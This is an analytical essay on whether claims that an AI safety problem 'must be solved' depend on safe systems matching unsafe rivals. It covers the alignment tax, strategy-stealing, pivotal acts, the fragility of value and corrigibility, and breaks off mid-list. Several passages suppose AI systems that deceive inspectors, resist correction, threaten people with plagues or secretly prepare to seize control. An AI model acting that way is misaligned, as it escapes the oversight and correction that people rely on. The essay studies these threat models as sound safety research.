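# Does AI safety require matching unsafe systems? The competitiveness premise behind claims that a problem must be solved

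## What does it mean to say a safety problem must be solved?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including the extreme case of humans permanently losing control of them. Writers in the field often claim that researchers must solve a particular technical problem before such systems can be safe. Whether a necessity claim like this is true depends on how capable the safe system has to be, which writers frequently leave unstated.

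Most necessity claims concern alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users intend, and not to seek power against their wishes. One of two recurring problems within alignment is value specification, which means stating, or having a machine learn, what humans value well enough for a powerful system to act on it. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Paul Christiano (2017) argues that engineers can already write down an objective for an artificial agent that runs a profit-maximising company, even if the agents they can train are weak. Maintaining law and order is much harder to turn into a precise objective, and a sophisticated system can game any simple substitute for it.

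The other problem is interpretability, which means finding ways to understand a model's internal computations, beyond observing its behaviour. In his preparatory notes for *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes checking an AI system's output from checking the process that produced it. Interpretability is a way to check the process, and its appeal grows as systems produce work that people can no longer judge by looking at it.

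Hubinger (2020) makes a typical, hedged necessity claim in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. He doubts that humans inspecting a finished model for deception would catch one that is actively trying to fool them. He writes that building the checks into training seems "likely to be necessary" to catch such a model. Other authors deny necessity claims outright. In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai and colleagues (2023) hold that alignment is only one route to safety guarantees, and in their opinion not the best one.

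Read literally, nearly all claims that a safety problem must be solved are false, since anyone can build something harmless. Christiano notes in passing that a developer who wants to avoid building an unsafe AI system can build a spreadsheet instead, and that the only question is "how much you have to sacrifice to do it." Nobody had to specify human values to make spreadsheets safe. So a necessity claim is worth discussing only if it also requires the safe system to do much more than a spreadsheet can.

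### Necessity relative to a required capability

Write c* for the required capability, the level that a safe system must reach for a given plan to succeed. Call a design admissible if it is safe and its capability is at least c*, and write A(c*) for the set of all admissible designs. Then, for any problem S:

**S is necessary relative to c* if and only if every design in A(c*) solves S.**

If we lower the requirement from c* to a smaller value c′, every safe design that reaches c* also reaches c′, so A(c*) is a subset of A(c′). Any design in A(c*) that does without S is therefore also in A(c′), which means that if S is unnecessary at c*, it is unnecessary at c′ too. Lowering the requirement can make S unnecessary, but it can never make S necessary. Each problem therefore has a single threshold, which is the capability of the most capable safe design that leaves S unsolved, and S is necessary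 exactly when the requirement exceeds that threshold.

Suppose, for example, that the best unsafe system scores 100 on some scale of capability, and that only three designs could be safe.

| Design | Capability | Safe if S remains unsolved? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | No |
| B | 85 | Yes |
| C | 60 | Yes |

If the plan requires a score from 86 to 100, only design A qualifies, so S is necessary. If it requires only 85, design B also qualifies and S is no longer necessary. Lowering the requirement to 60 adds design C, which makes no further difference to S. Two researchers could agree on every entry in this table and still disagree about whether anyone must solve S, because one thinks a safe system has to match the best unsafe one and the other thinks 80 is enough. Technical results about the three designs would not settle their dispute, even though it would look technical.

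The definition has an awkward consequence when the requirement is set too high. No safe design in the example reaches 120, so at that requirement the set of admissible designs is empty. The condition "every admissible design solves S" then holds trivially, as it would for any irrelevant problem. This is a reason to abandon the plan but no reason to work on S. An argument for working on S therefore has to show, besides necessity, that some safe design which solves S reaches c*. Solving S may also be necessary without being sufficient for safety. The example stipulates that design A is safe once its builders solve S, but a real design might need several other things as well.

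Carlsmith's notes already include the capabilities a system should have among the six components of a safety goal. The other five are the things the system must not do, the tasks people can get it to perform, the competitiveness of the techniques used, the degree of confidence wanted in all this, and whether the techniques would carry over to more capable models. The number c* summarizes much of that list, and a claim that omits c* is incomplete, just as "this bridge is strong enough" is incomplete without a stated load.

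### No known design and no possible design

The definition covers every possible safe design that reaches c*, but researchers only have a list of the designs someone has thought of. The claim that no known design avoids S is much weaker than the claim that no possible design does.

People who survey the known designs tend to acknowledge that other approaches may exist. Hubinger expects many new proposals beyond his eleven, and he deliberately excludes approaches that do not build advanced AI through machine learning, such as a different foundation for AI or worldwide coordination against building it. Christiano, who wants alignment methods that are at once secure, competitive and scalable, thinks it is very hard to tell in advance what is possible, and would keep looking until he finds a fundamental obstruction. Replying to Christiano's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objects that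 researchers may never find such an obstruction even if the goal is impossible, and may spend years on a standard that good outcomes never required. In his view, Christiano's three demands "don't seem strictly necessary". Meeting them would be sufficient, but it is easy to mistake a sufficient condition for a necessary one, particularly when it is also a good target for research.

Still, a failed search for alternatives is some evidence that few or none exist. In the philosophy of science, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2015), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask under which conditions scientists' failure to find an alternative to a theory confirms the theory. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, replies that their proof begs the question against an empiricist, who does not already accept that anything besides empirical evidence can confirm a theory. A necessity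 claim largely avoids this dispute because it needs only the inference from a failed search to a low estimate of how many alternatives exist. The strength of that inference depends on how good the search was.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone starts at even odds on whether a safe design exists that reaches c* without solving S. If the search so far had a 20% chance of finding such a design, assuming one exists, its failure lowers the probability from 50% to about 44%. If the search had a 90% chance, the probability falls to about 9%. A young field with few researchers is closer to the first case. The threshold of 85 in the table is therefore the best score that anyone knows how to reach safely without S, and the true figure could be higher but not lower.

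### Competitive in what respect?

The competitiveness requirement is that a safe system come close to the best unsafe system. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes three ways it can do so, which a single measure of capability would hide. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as competing systems. It is cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less to build or operate than they do. It is date-competitive if its developers can create it sooner than others can create competing systems, or not much later.

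Whether performance, cost or date matters most depends on how the future goes. Kokotajlo illustrates this with three scenarios, without claiming that they are the most likely. In the first, a single system improves so fast past a certain point that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project that takes 100 days longer than its rival to build its system loses, even if that system is twice as capable and half the price. In the second, billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy across several decades. The designs with the best combination of performance and cost prevail, and the date hardly matters. In the third, powerful factions scheme against one another for almost a decade, and the quality of their AI advisers matters far more than the price.

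Hubinger covers the same considerations with two categories. A training procedure has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead, and performance competitiveness if the resulting system would do the work that people want advanced AI for. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps this division but renames the first category implementation competitiveness. Hubinger's version is handy for judging a particular training method. Kokotajlo's has the advantage of separating cost from date, since one scheme may be ready now but need enormous computing power, while another would be cheap to run but is years from working.

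The formal definition carries over if the requirement c* becomes a minimum performance, a maximum cost and a latest date. Relaxing any of these can only add admissible designs. The date adds a complication that is missing from the one-number version, because solving S takes time. Kokotajlo rates value learning, meaning schemes that train state-of-the-art systems to have human values, as very performance-competitive, fairly cost-competitive and not very date-competitive, since it is probably harder to get right than other proposals. He calls these ratings "mere hot takes", and they are six years old. But if they are roughly correct, a fierce race helps value learning by excluding slower or weaker systems that do without value specification, and may also exclude value learning itself because it arrives too late, which could leave no admissible designs.

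The extra cost of making an AI system safe is usually called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk in which Christiano described it as the cost "that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. That cost can be developers' time, additional computing power or lost performance as well as money. Jan Leike, then head of a safety team at OpenAI, proposed measuring part of the tax as the percentage of extra computing power an aligned model needs at the time of use to regain its former performance on some task. A model that must always generate two answers and keep the better one therefore has a tax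 of 100%.

LessWrong's entry describes two extremes of the alignment tax. With no tax, developers lose nothing by aligning a system and have no reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the maximum, alignment sacrifices all of the system's performance, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. Some authors think the scale should include negative values. *The case for a negative alignment tax* disputes that no tax is the best case, and Kornai and colleagues expect their approach to yield a "safety dividend", in which more rational systems are both more capable and safer.

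In the example above, design B has a tax of 15 points of performance. Design A loses no performance but requires all the money and time needed to solve S. The choice is therefore between two taxes, which the word "necessary" tends to obscure. *Safety tax functions* suggests treating the tax as varying with the level of capability, so that "solving" the problem and "paying" for safety become special cases of one curve. To call S necessary is then to say that the tax for staying safe without S becomes prohibitive somewhere below c*. If the curve is merely steep there, we can conclude only that doing without S would mean a large tax. That may be a good reason to work on S, but unlike necessity, it can be weighed against other burdens.

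### From a necessity to a choice

Once c* is explicit, solving S is one of four options. Developers can also lower c* and use a weaker system that is safe without solving S, like design B; forgo the benefits of advanced AI, which is the spreadsheet option; or build the unsafe system and accept the risk. Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* distinguishes the technical facts of the problem, which are set by nature, from the range of such facts that a civilisation could cope with. One of his examples of a technical fact is how much performance developers would lose by keeping an AI agent's reasoning legible to humans. The rows of the table are also technical facts, but the required capability depends at least partly on what people decide to attempt and what they can induce others to do.

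Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), offers a vocabulary for the options. He starts from two goals. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against their designers' and users' intentions end up as the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Benefits means having access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, that is, of AI vastly better than humans at nearly every cognitive task. All three of the following outcomes achieve Safety:

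- Humanity *avoids* the alignment problem if it never builds superintelligent AI agents.
- It *handles* the problem if it builds them but does not become able to draw out their main beneficial capabilities safely. It might, for instance, use them only for mathematics, or only under severe restrictions.
- It *solves* the problem if it builds them, can safely draw out those capabilities, and so obtains Benefits as well.

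Avoiding the problem doesn't have to mean giving up Benefits. Carlsmith mentions other ways to get most of what superintelligence would offer, perhaps more slowly or at greater expense: AI systems with narrow abilities, large numbers of fast systems only somewhat better than humans, and enhanced human cognition. He calls Safety with Benefits "victory" and Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure", and he would accept the latter if necessary. Hubinger is less willing to accept it. He grants that doing nothing is quite safe in itself, but finds it unacceptable because it does not improve on what would have happened by default, which depends on what everyone else does in the meantime.

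Solving a particular problem may well be necessary for solving alignment in Carlsmith's sense but unnecessary for avoiding or handling the alignment problem. A claim that the problem must be solved conflates these outcomes if it doesn't specify one. Carlsmith doubts that AI systems need to share human values completely to deliver the main benefits of superintelligence.

### The deletion test

To test whether an argument that researchers must solve S depends on competition, we can remove every premise that the safe system has to keep up with unsafe ones in performance, cost or timing, and keep all the other premises. If the conclusion no longer follows, the argument depends on competition.

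The test has to leave everything else in place, including any demand on capability that doesn't come from rivals. A plan can require a certain capability because its task is hard. If one deleted all demands on capability, the spreadsheet would count as an alternative again and every necessity claim would fail, so the test would be useless. Suppose that the purpose in the example is medical research, and that it takes a score of 70. An argument that S is necessary for this purpose because rivals will build systems that score 100 fails the test, since design B is good enough without the rivals. If medical research takes a score of 90, the argument passes, and S would be necessary even for a developer alone in the world. An argument would also pass if it showed that no design is both useful and safe without S, because then no useful level of c* lies below the threshold.

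Real arguments often mix the two sources of c*. Christiano gives two objections to settling for AI that does not exceed human performance. People would give up a huge amount of value, and the arrangement would be unstable because it would last only as long as everyone with access to AI held back. The deletion test removes the second objection and leaves the first. The first is about how much value superhuman performance adds, so a reader may accept it as a good reason to want superhuman systems without concluding that safety requires them.

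An argument that fails the test may still have a true conclusion, because the rivals may exist and the pressure from them may be as strong as the author supposes. The conclusion then rests on a claim about developers and governments, and needs evidence about them. It also depends on how closely a safe system has to match the others. Carlsmith asks only that safety techniques be competitive enough for the competition at stake. If a score of 85 is competitive enough, S is unnecessary in the example even with the rivals put back in.

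## Why should a safe system be as capable as an unsafe one?

Writers on AI safety give several reasons for requiring a safe system to be highly capable. Some are about rivals who would build unsafe systems, others are about a task the safe system has to perform, and one is about the standard researchers should set for their own work.

### Uncompetitive methods and unilateral caution

In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano argues that a developer cannot avoid trouble by unilaterally adopting an uncompetitive alignment method. If no one knows how to make safe systems as efficient as the best unsafe ones, developers who want reliable control must give up some efficiency. By default, the most efficient systems will then come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or from people who would welcome unaligned AI. A cautious developer's system may be perfectly safe,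 but that does not make the other systems safer.

Governments could prevent this race to the bottom by requiring investment in alignment or restricting which systems developers may deploy. Christiano expects such rules to be hard to enforce within a country and harder still between countries, since a country that handicaps its own AI industry could fall behind a less prudent one. He still believes society will be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency for alignment, though coordination becomes harder as that loss grows. His argument is therefore a reason to make the alignment tax as low as possible, but it does not identify a level at which safety becomes unattainable.

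His own very demanding standard of success is that the fraction of resources developers spend on alignment, including the extra resources needed to run aligned systems, should fall towards zero as total resources grow and AI systems become more powerful. Alignment would meet this standard if it took the square root of total resources, which is 10% of 100 units but only 1% of 10,000. A constant share of 10% would fail, even if every developer could easily spare it.

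Christiano's argument about unilateral caution depends on the developer having rivals. Without them, a developer who uses an inefficient method loses only some efficiency.

In a 2018 interview, Christiano went further and said that competitive pressure is "in some sense" the only reason there is a problem. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, people who worried about AI could keep to their own land and develop it slowly and carefully. In reality, slow developers lose ground even without violence, because most resources are still unclaimed and faster technological progress secures a larger share of them. For example, we would expect a country with a ten-year lead in technology to expand into space first and claim more there.

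He then qualified the claim. Even without competition, many people would deploy AI as soon as it was practical, because they want to be richer next year. He guessed that the problem would then be perhaps a third as large. This was an offhand estimate, with no model behind it, of the size of the risk rather than the capability required. Still, impatience is a source of pressure that the deletion test does not remove. It mainly means that a safe design must be ready sooner, because impatient people will not wait for one. A society without rivals could decide to be more patient, but a developer cannot make that decision for its rivals.

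### The strategy-stealing assumption

The argument so far explains why unsafe systems might be more efficient, but not why their owners, or the systems themselves, would end up in charge. Christiano's account of how competition determines the long-run future rests on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory, where mathematicians prove that the second player in certain games has no guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could use it too. His argument runs as follows:

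1. Unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%.
2. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources.
3. Assume that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it, which matters because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run.
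4. The AI and the 99 groups are then in symmetrical positions, so each can expect a hundredth of the total influence. Humans end up with 99% of it.

Accumulating money is the simplest example of a strategy that humans could steal. If an unaligned AI finds a profitable line of business, an aligned AI can enter the same business and pay the profits to its human owners. Christiano credits the conclusion to Jessica Taylor, who studied coalitions in games with a fixed total payoff. But her theorems cover much narrower cases, so applying them to the whole world is an analogy. One holds only for a very specific type of game, and the other requires a coalition of a certain size that knows the other players' strategies in advance.

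Step 3 depends on competitiveness, because the human groups can keep pace only if their AI systems are about as good as the unaligned ones. Christiano considers a failure to align AI the most important way the assumption could break down. If every sufficiently smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips, but people with other goals could not copy it.

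The effect of an alignment tax depends on whether it compounds. Suppose alignment halves each human group's influence once, leaving the humans with 49.5 units in total against the AI's one. They still hold 98% of all influence. Suppose instead that alignment slows growth, so that human resources grow by 10% a year and the AI's by 20%. The AI overtakes all the humans combined after about 53 years, and after a century the humans hold less than 2%. A large majority can survive a heavy one-time loss, but persistently slower growth eventually makes it a small minority, unless someone interferes with the competition first.

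Christiano points out that in practice a large majority could stop a minority from doing something bad without copying it. Humans with 99% of the world's resources might shut down the unaligned AI long before the difference in growth mattered, and so would not need to match it. This reply is weaker if humans start with a smaller share. The 99% is an optimistic assumption, because developers who cannot align their systems may deploy unaligned ones widely, and those systems could then control most of the resources from early on.

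### Failures that better alignment would not fix

Christiano lists eleven ways in which strategy-stealing could fail, and most of them would remain even if alignment took no extra work and made an AI no less capable. Several arise because humans are vulnerable in ways that machines are not. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague, and humans may have no equally effective threat in return. If an aligned AI's goal is whatever a particular person wants, an opponent can also redirect the AI by manipulating that person.

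Bargaining can favour a minority too. If 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, the minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half of everything. The majority cannot make the same threat if it cares about the world surviving. Reckless agents can also use productive but dangerous technologies that cautious agents avoid, and AI systems with simple, explicit goals may merge into one efficient coalition more easily than humans would.

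Another difference is that humans want things in the present. If the AI devotes all its resources to influencing the future and humans devote only a tenth of theirs, Christiano would not be surprised if the AI ended up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He regards this as a one-time advantage that a majority could take back, for instance by taxing savers. He concedes that the assumption isn't really true, but thinks it is close enough to be a useful starting point.

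Critics argue that if an AI with 1% of the resources can secretly prepare to kill everyone else, humans who learn of the plan after the attack cannot steal it. Defenders reply that humans need not copy an opponent's moves one at a time, because the assumption is only that an equally good strategy exists. That is a fair reading, but the equally good strategy here would be to find the hostile AI and stop it early, which depends on detecting it in time. A more capable safe system would then help only if it improved detection.

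Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI risk, raises a different objection. An AI that defers to its user's short-term preferences will respect the user's mistakes, while an unaligned AI takes advantage of them. The deference meant to make the AI safe would then also make it less competitive. Christiano replies that the preferences he has in mind include acquiring flexible influence and remaining in control of it. An AI could serve such preferences well without its user understanding every strategy it uses. Whether people could still correct such a system is a separate, substantial question. Wei Dai also suspects Christiano of using a narrow notion of short-term preferences when arguing for safety and a broader one when arguing for competitiveness.

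Carlsmith takes the worry further in a July 2025 talk. He argues that even if people could point AI at any goal they liked without giving anything up, good values might lose because of their content. He distinguishes this from an arms race, in which all parties would prefer smaller arsenals and so have a reason to agree on them. His main example is a "locust-like" value system that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such agents might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would agree to avoid this waste, since it wants the galaxy for paperclips, but the locusts would gain nothing from such an agreement. Good agents may face milder handicaps of the same kind if they refuse to lie and steal, or take time to reflect before acting.

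Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locust-like values, though he finds the necessary top-down control frightening in itself. A commenter on the talk was less worried and put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space conflicts at perhaps 80%, so that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's expected value by only about 20%. Nobody has much evidence for either view. But making safe systems more capable would not remove a disadvantage that comes from the values themselves, and matching the locusts completely would mean giving up the values that made the contest worth winning. Carlsmith's worry is therefore a better reason to limit competition than to require safe systems to be more capable.

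### A strict standard for research

Christiano also wants competitive methods because the standard is easier to apply in research. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, he says it is easy to tell when a method is plausibly competitive, but very hard to tell how far an uncompetitive one will fall behind. Suppose an alignment method requires developers to avoid some training technique. The method will be at a disadvantage if that technique turns out to be useful, but nobody can say in advance how large the disadvantage will be. Researchers who settle for a method that seems likely to be good enough can easily fool themselves, and he thinks a stricter standard helps prevent this.

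He adds that researchers do not know which techniques will produce the most powerful AI systems. A method that works with every technique they can foresee is more likely to work with unforeseen ones.

These are good reasons for choosing a research target, but they do not answer Rohin Shah's objection that safety may not require reaching it. A strict standard rules out design B from the earlier example without establishing whether its score of 85 would have been enough, because the standard is meant to spare researchers from estimating that.

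Christiano seems to accept this. He allows that the goals may need to be weakened slightly, and says that understanding why they were impossible would help people prepare institutions to cope with the limits of alignment. His methodological reason still depends indirectly on competition, because researchers' difficulty in estimating how uncompetitive a method is would not matter if there were no rivals.

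### Pivotal acts

Other arguments require the safe system to perform a particular task, whatever its rivals can do. The best-known example is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where Yudkowsky argues that developers must align an AI that can carry out a pivotal act, meaning an act that prevents other people from building an unaligned AI that destroys the world.

He argues that the leading developer has limited time. Computing hardware is widespread and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving, so he expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A weak system might be safe, but building one would not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the leading developer must use its AI to stop everyone else.

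Yudkowsky illustrates how much power this takes with the example of burning all GPUs, the processors used to train AI. He does not advocate doing so, and he calls it a mild overestimate of what is required. He also argues that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning ones that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform. If a weak, safe system could prevent others from building dangerous AI, he reasons, people could probably do it now without AI. Developers would therefore have to run a system capable of killing everyone and rely on its design to keep it from doing so.

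Yudkowsky's safety standard, by contrast, is modest. He would accept a system that performs a pivotal act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks the alignment problem is so hard because a system must meet this standard while also being very capable.

A fixed threshold like this works differently from a requirement to keep up with rivals. Suppose the best unsafe systems now score 70 and improve by 10 points a year, and humans risk losing control once those systems pass 100. As in the earlier example, design A scores 100 but needs a solution to S, and design B scores 85 without one.

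| | Rivals gain 10 points a year | Rivals gain 5 points a year | Rivals stop for good below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A safe system must stay within 15 points of its rivals** | Design B is good enough for 3 years | Design B is good enough for 6 years | Design B remains good enough |
| **A safe system must score 90 to perform a pivotal act** | Design B is never good enough; 3 years to solve S | Design B is never good enough; 6 years to solve S | Nobody needs a pivotal act |

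If rivals slow down, a safe system needs less capability to keep up with them at any given date. The capability needed for a pivotal act does not depend on rivals' progress, so a slowdown only gives developers longer to reach it. If rivals stop permanently, the act is no longer needed. The capability required for the act may depend on who the rivals are, because stopping a few large laboratories would presumably take less power than stopping everyone with enough processors.

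Without rivals, therefore, Yudkowsky's reason for wanting such a capable system disappears. He counts as a rival anyone who could eventually build dangerous AI, even if nobody is racing today. He thinks that if the powerful actors all held back, the deadline would come later but would still exist, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Even without rivals, developers would still have to get alignment right on their first attempt with a dangerously capable system, which he considers a grave challenge even with unlimited time. But they could put off that attempt for as long as they liked.

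The same logic explains why MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, changed its strategy. It worked mainly on technical research until about 2022 and has since turned to public warnings and a draft international agreement (MIRI, 2025). In *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, The Decoder quotes Yudkowsky as saying he would call his recent book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down. Such a treaty would serve the same purpose as a pivotal act without requiring a superhuman system.

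Christiano rejects the idea of a pivotal act in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), arguing that aligned AI can greatly reduce the danger without any single decisive act. It can speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. He expects AI systems to become useful for alignment research well before they are catastrophically dangerous, which Yudkowsky doubts.

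These three contributions require different levels of capability. A system far behind the best unsafe one could still advance research or provide a persuasive demonstration. But safe systems could use up the opportunities for rapid growth only if they were nearly as good as unsafe ones, since otherwise the unsafe ones would find opportunities the safe ones had missed. Christiano replaces Yudkowsky's threshold with several lower ones, but he also brings back a version of the requirement that safe systems keep up with unsafe ones.

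He also objects to pivotal acts on political grounds. A laboratory with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks traditional policy influence has better odds, although its success would be historically unusual. *Pivotal Act Intentions* adds that a team planning such an act would feel pressure to use its technology before competitors could shut the team down or defend themselves, and might therefore do something rash. If so, planning a pivotal act to stop dangerous rivals would make the team itself more dangerous.

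### Transition benefits

Carlsmith's account of what a safe system should be able to do is less dramatic. He cares most about "transition benefits", meaning help in managing the arrival of advanced AI. A superintelligent system could help people make the next generation of AI safe, or tell them that it can't. It could also address urgent risks from incautious developers, improve cooperation between the main actors, and advise on difficult ethical and strategic decisions. Curing cancer would not count as a transition benefit, although it would be a great benefit of superintelligence.

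Competition explains only some of the tasks on this list. Without rivals, nobody would need protection from incautious developers, and there would be less cooperation to arrange. People would still want good advice on what to do next and on whether a more powerful system would be safe. Even a sole developer would therefore need a system capable enough to give this advice, although that developer could also decide not to build the next system.

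The required capability also doesn't have to be superintelligence. Carlsmith sees a case for aiming first at systems closer to human level, perhaps with uneven abilities, that could already radically improve the safety situation. He writes about superintelligence partly because he thinks people may benefit from considering its distinctive challenges early. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, he deliberately defines solving alignment as more than safe access to some minimal capability that developers would then use to make the world safer. His definition is therefore not a list of what survival requires.

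### How competitive is competitive enough?

Carlsmith distinguishes two standards of competitiveness. Fully competitive safety means being able to scale safely to the most powerful AI physically possible while keeping up with even extremely incautious developers. This would require an extremely low alignment tax at every level of capability. Adequately competitive safety means that the tax is low enough, given the actual competitors, to avoid loss of control.

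Carlsmith thinks adequately competitive safety is enough, and in one respect this is true by definition. If humans avoid losing control, their safety methods must have been competitive enough, however burdensome they were. He also gives a substantive reason to expect the actual competition to be less demanding than the worst case. Nearly everyone has an interest in avoiding a loss of control, including developers who start out reckless. Better information about the risks may make these developers more careful, and other developers can share safety techniques that make caution less burdensome. These changes would lower the level of capability that safe systems need.

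Carlsmith's adequate standard requires, by definition, exactly as much competitiveness as safety needs, but nobody can check in advance whether a system meets it. To know whether a tax of 15 points is low enough, one would have to know how many competitors there will be, how cautious they are, how much power they hold and how they will respond to warnings. Christiano adopts his strict standard to avoid such estimates. It is easier to apply but may require far more than safety does.

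Carlsmith allows that the adequate standard could be hard to meet even after alignment is solved. On his account, a developer could gain safe access to superintelligence and still be unable to prevent a loss of control soon afterwards. A rogue AI might already be at large, the developer might have too little power relative to less cautious actors, or its safety methods might not keep up in a continuing race. If the developer had 99% of the world's resources, however, it might be able to accept a considerable alignment tax.

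## Does the case for specifying human values depend on competition?

Early writing on AI safety relied heavily on stories about careless wishes, in which a powerful machine grants a request and ruins something the wisher forgot to mention. Many readers concluded that nobody can safely build a powerful AI without first working out how to specify human values. Several arguments lead to that conclusion, and some depend on competition much more than others.

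### The fragility of value

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes a chosen outcome more likely by resetting time when something else happens. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, so you set the device to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. You wanted her alive, healthy and not traumatised, but you specified only her distance from the building. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

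He defended the same conclusion in a 2011 conference paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the task of getting suitable values into a machine the value-loading problem. As an argument for working on that task, the reasoning has six steps:

1. Human values have many independent parts, and no simple rule captures them all.
2. An AI that optimises hard for a goal will sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out if this raises its score.
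3. A superintelligent AI will optimise this hard, and nobody will be able to stop it or correct its goal.
4. So unless its goal covers everything people value, the AI will destroy much of what they value.
5. Somebody has to build such an AI.
6. So researchers must solve value specification.

The usual argument for premise 1 contrasts values with facts. According to *Complexity of value*, a reference article on the idea, an AI trained to solve many different problems correctly should acquire a general ability to find the truth, which would carry over to unfamiliar problems. Humans, similarly, came to understand general relativity although their ancestors never faced anything like it. If goodness has no similarly simple core, an AI that behaves well on three kinds of problem may behave badly on a very different fourth kind.

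People might endorse a simple goal after enough reflection, even if they would not give an AI with that goal control of the world today. That possibility is a reason to take more time before choosing a goal, but it doesn't support building such an AI now.

The Outcome Pump's arithmetic shows how much premise 2 depends on what "hard" means. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the device resets time with 99% probability if a coin lands heads and 1% if it lands tails, which turns even odds into 99 to 1 in favor of tails. In general, the device multiplies the original odds between two outcomes by the ratio of their chances of not triggering a reset.

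Suppose firefighters have a 10% chance of rescuing your mother, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that an explosion throws her out of the building. If the device treats all futures in which she is outside alike, the rescue remains 100,000 times more likely than the explosion, so if she gets out, it is almost certainly with a firefighter. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the settings favour it by more than 100,000 to one because it throws her farther.

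A commenter on the essay raised this objection, and it seems correct within limits. Someone who asks a powerful system for a modest improvement will mostly get ordinary solutions. That protection weakens when ordinary solutions are very unlikely, as they might be for a disease that nobody knows how to cure, or when people want the best possible result instead of a good one.

Yudkowsky also limits the argument's scope. He describes three kinds of genies: those that share your judgement, those for which no wish is safe, and those that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". The argument doesn't cover the third kind, so even on his account value specification becomes necessary only above some level of capability.

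Premise 3 is more controversial. The fragility argument seems to require what Carlsmith calls complete alignment, which means building superintelligent AI that fully shares the values people would endorse at the end of an ideal process of reflection, whether developers describe those values directly or have the AI work them out. He does not think people need complete alignment to get the main benefits of superintelligence.

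The argument for complete alignment assumes that nobody can contain the AI's optimisation by limiting its options. It also assumes that internal rules, such as a rule against lying, would not restrain the AI, and that people could not correct it or shut it down after noticing a problem. Carlsmith takes none of this for granted, and he is unsure how fragile values are. He does not prove that people can restrain a superintelligence, so he has not refuted these assumptions. But an argument that complete alignment is necessary has to show that they are true.

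Premises 1 to 4 pass the deletion test because they do not mention rivals. If someone builds a superintelligent optimiser that nobody can correct, its goal has to be right even if no one else has any AI. Premise 5 is the weak point in the argument.

### Why would anyone build an AI that nobody can correct?

Competition is one possible reason to specify human values. Waiting for people to approve its decisions slows an AI down, so developers who remove the approval step may pull ahead. Competition also limits the time developers have to make AI safe. In an early text, Yudkowsky described a project that would have to solve the technical problems of safe AI before anyone else threw together a system that merely improved itself.

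A race less clearly favours an AI with fully specified values. A developer who wants to put such an AI permanently in charge needs it to win only once, because rivals no longer matter after that. This plan can work despite a good deal of inefficiency if the developer starts with a large lead. Without that lead, having to specify human values is a serious handicap, because a rival who skips this step may finish sooner. Competition may therefore be a reason to want an autonomous AI while making it harder to give that AI the right values.

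A technical reason for specifying human values would be that any superintelligent AI with long-term goals becomes impossible to correct. Developers would then have to specify its goals perfectly or refrain from building it. A developer without rivals could refrain for as long as it liked, so it would need perfect specification to have such an AI but not to be safe.

People may also want an AI to run the world for them. Carlsmith observes that this benefit requires complete alignment almost by definition, and he is content to set it aside. But he worries about a more gradual version, in which AI systems make choices that people find hard to understand, and people are tempted to defer to them about more and more things, even without direct economic or military competition. A society without rivals could come to depend on systems it no longer knows how to correct. This risk is a problem for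 the view that removing competition would be enough, but it supports preserving the ability to correct AI at least as much as it supports specifying values.

Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the fragility of human values, does not conclude that developers must specify those values before building their first powerful system. *AGI Ruin* distinguishes building an AI with exactly the right values from building a corrigible AI, which accepts correction and somehow does not seize control even though it lacks our exact values. He considers the first approach too difficult for an initial attempt, but he is also very pessimistic about the second.

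### Do limited systems need values anyway?

Corrigibility and similar limits look like a way to avoid specifying values. Another is low impact, which means that an AI does its task while changing little else. Some researchers think these limits bring the original problem back:

1. To respect such a limit, an AI needs a standard for what counts as correction, manipulation or a large impact.
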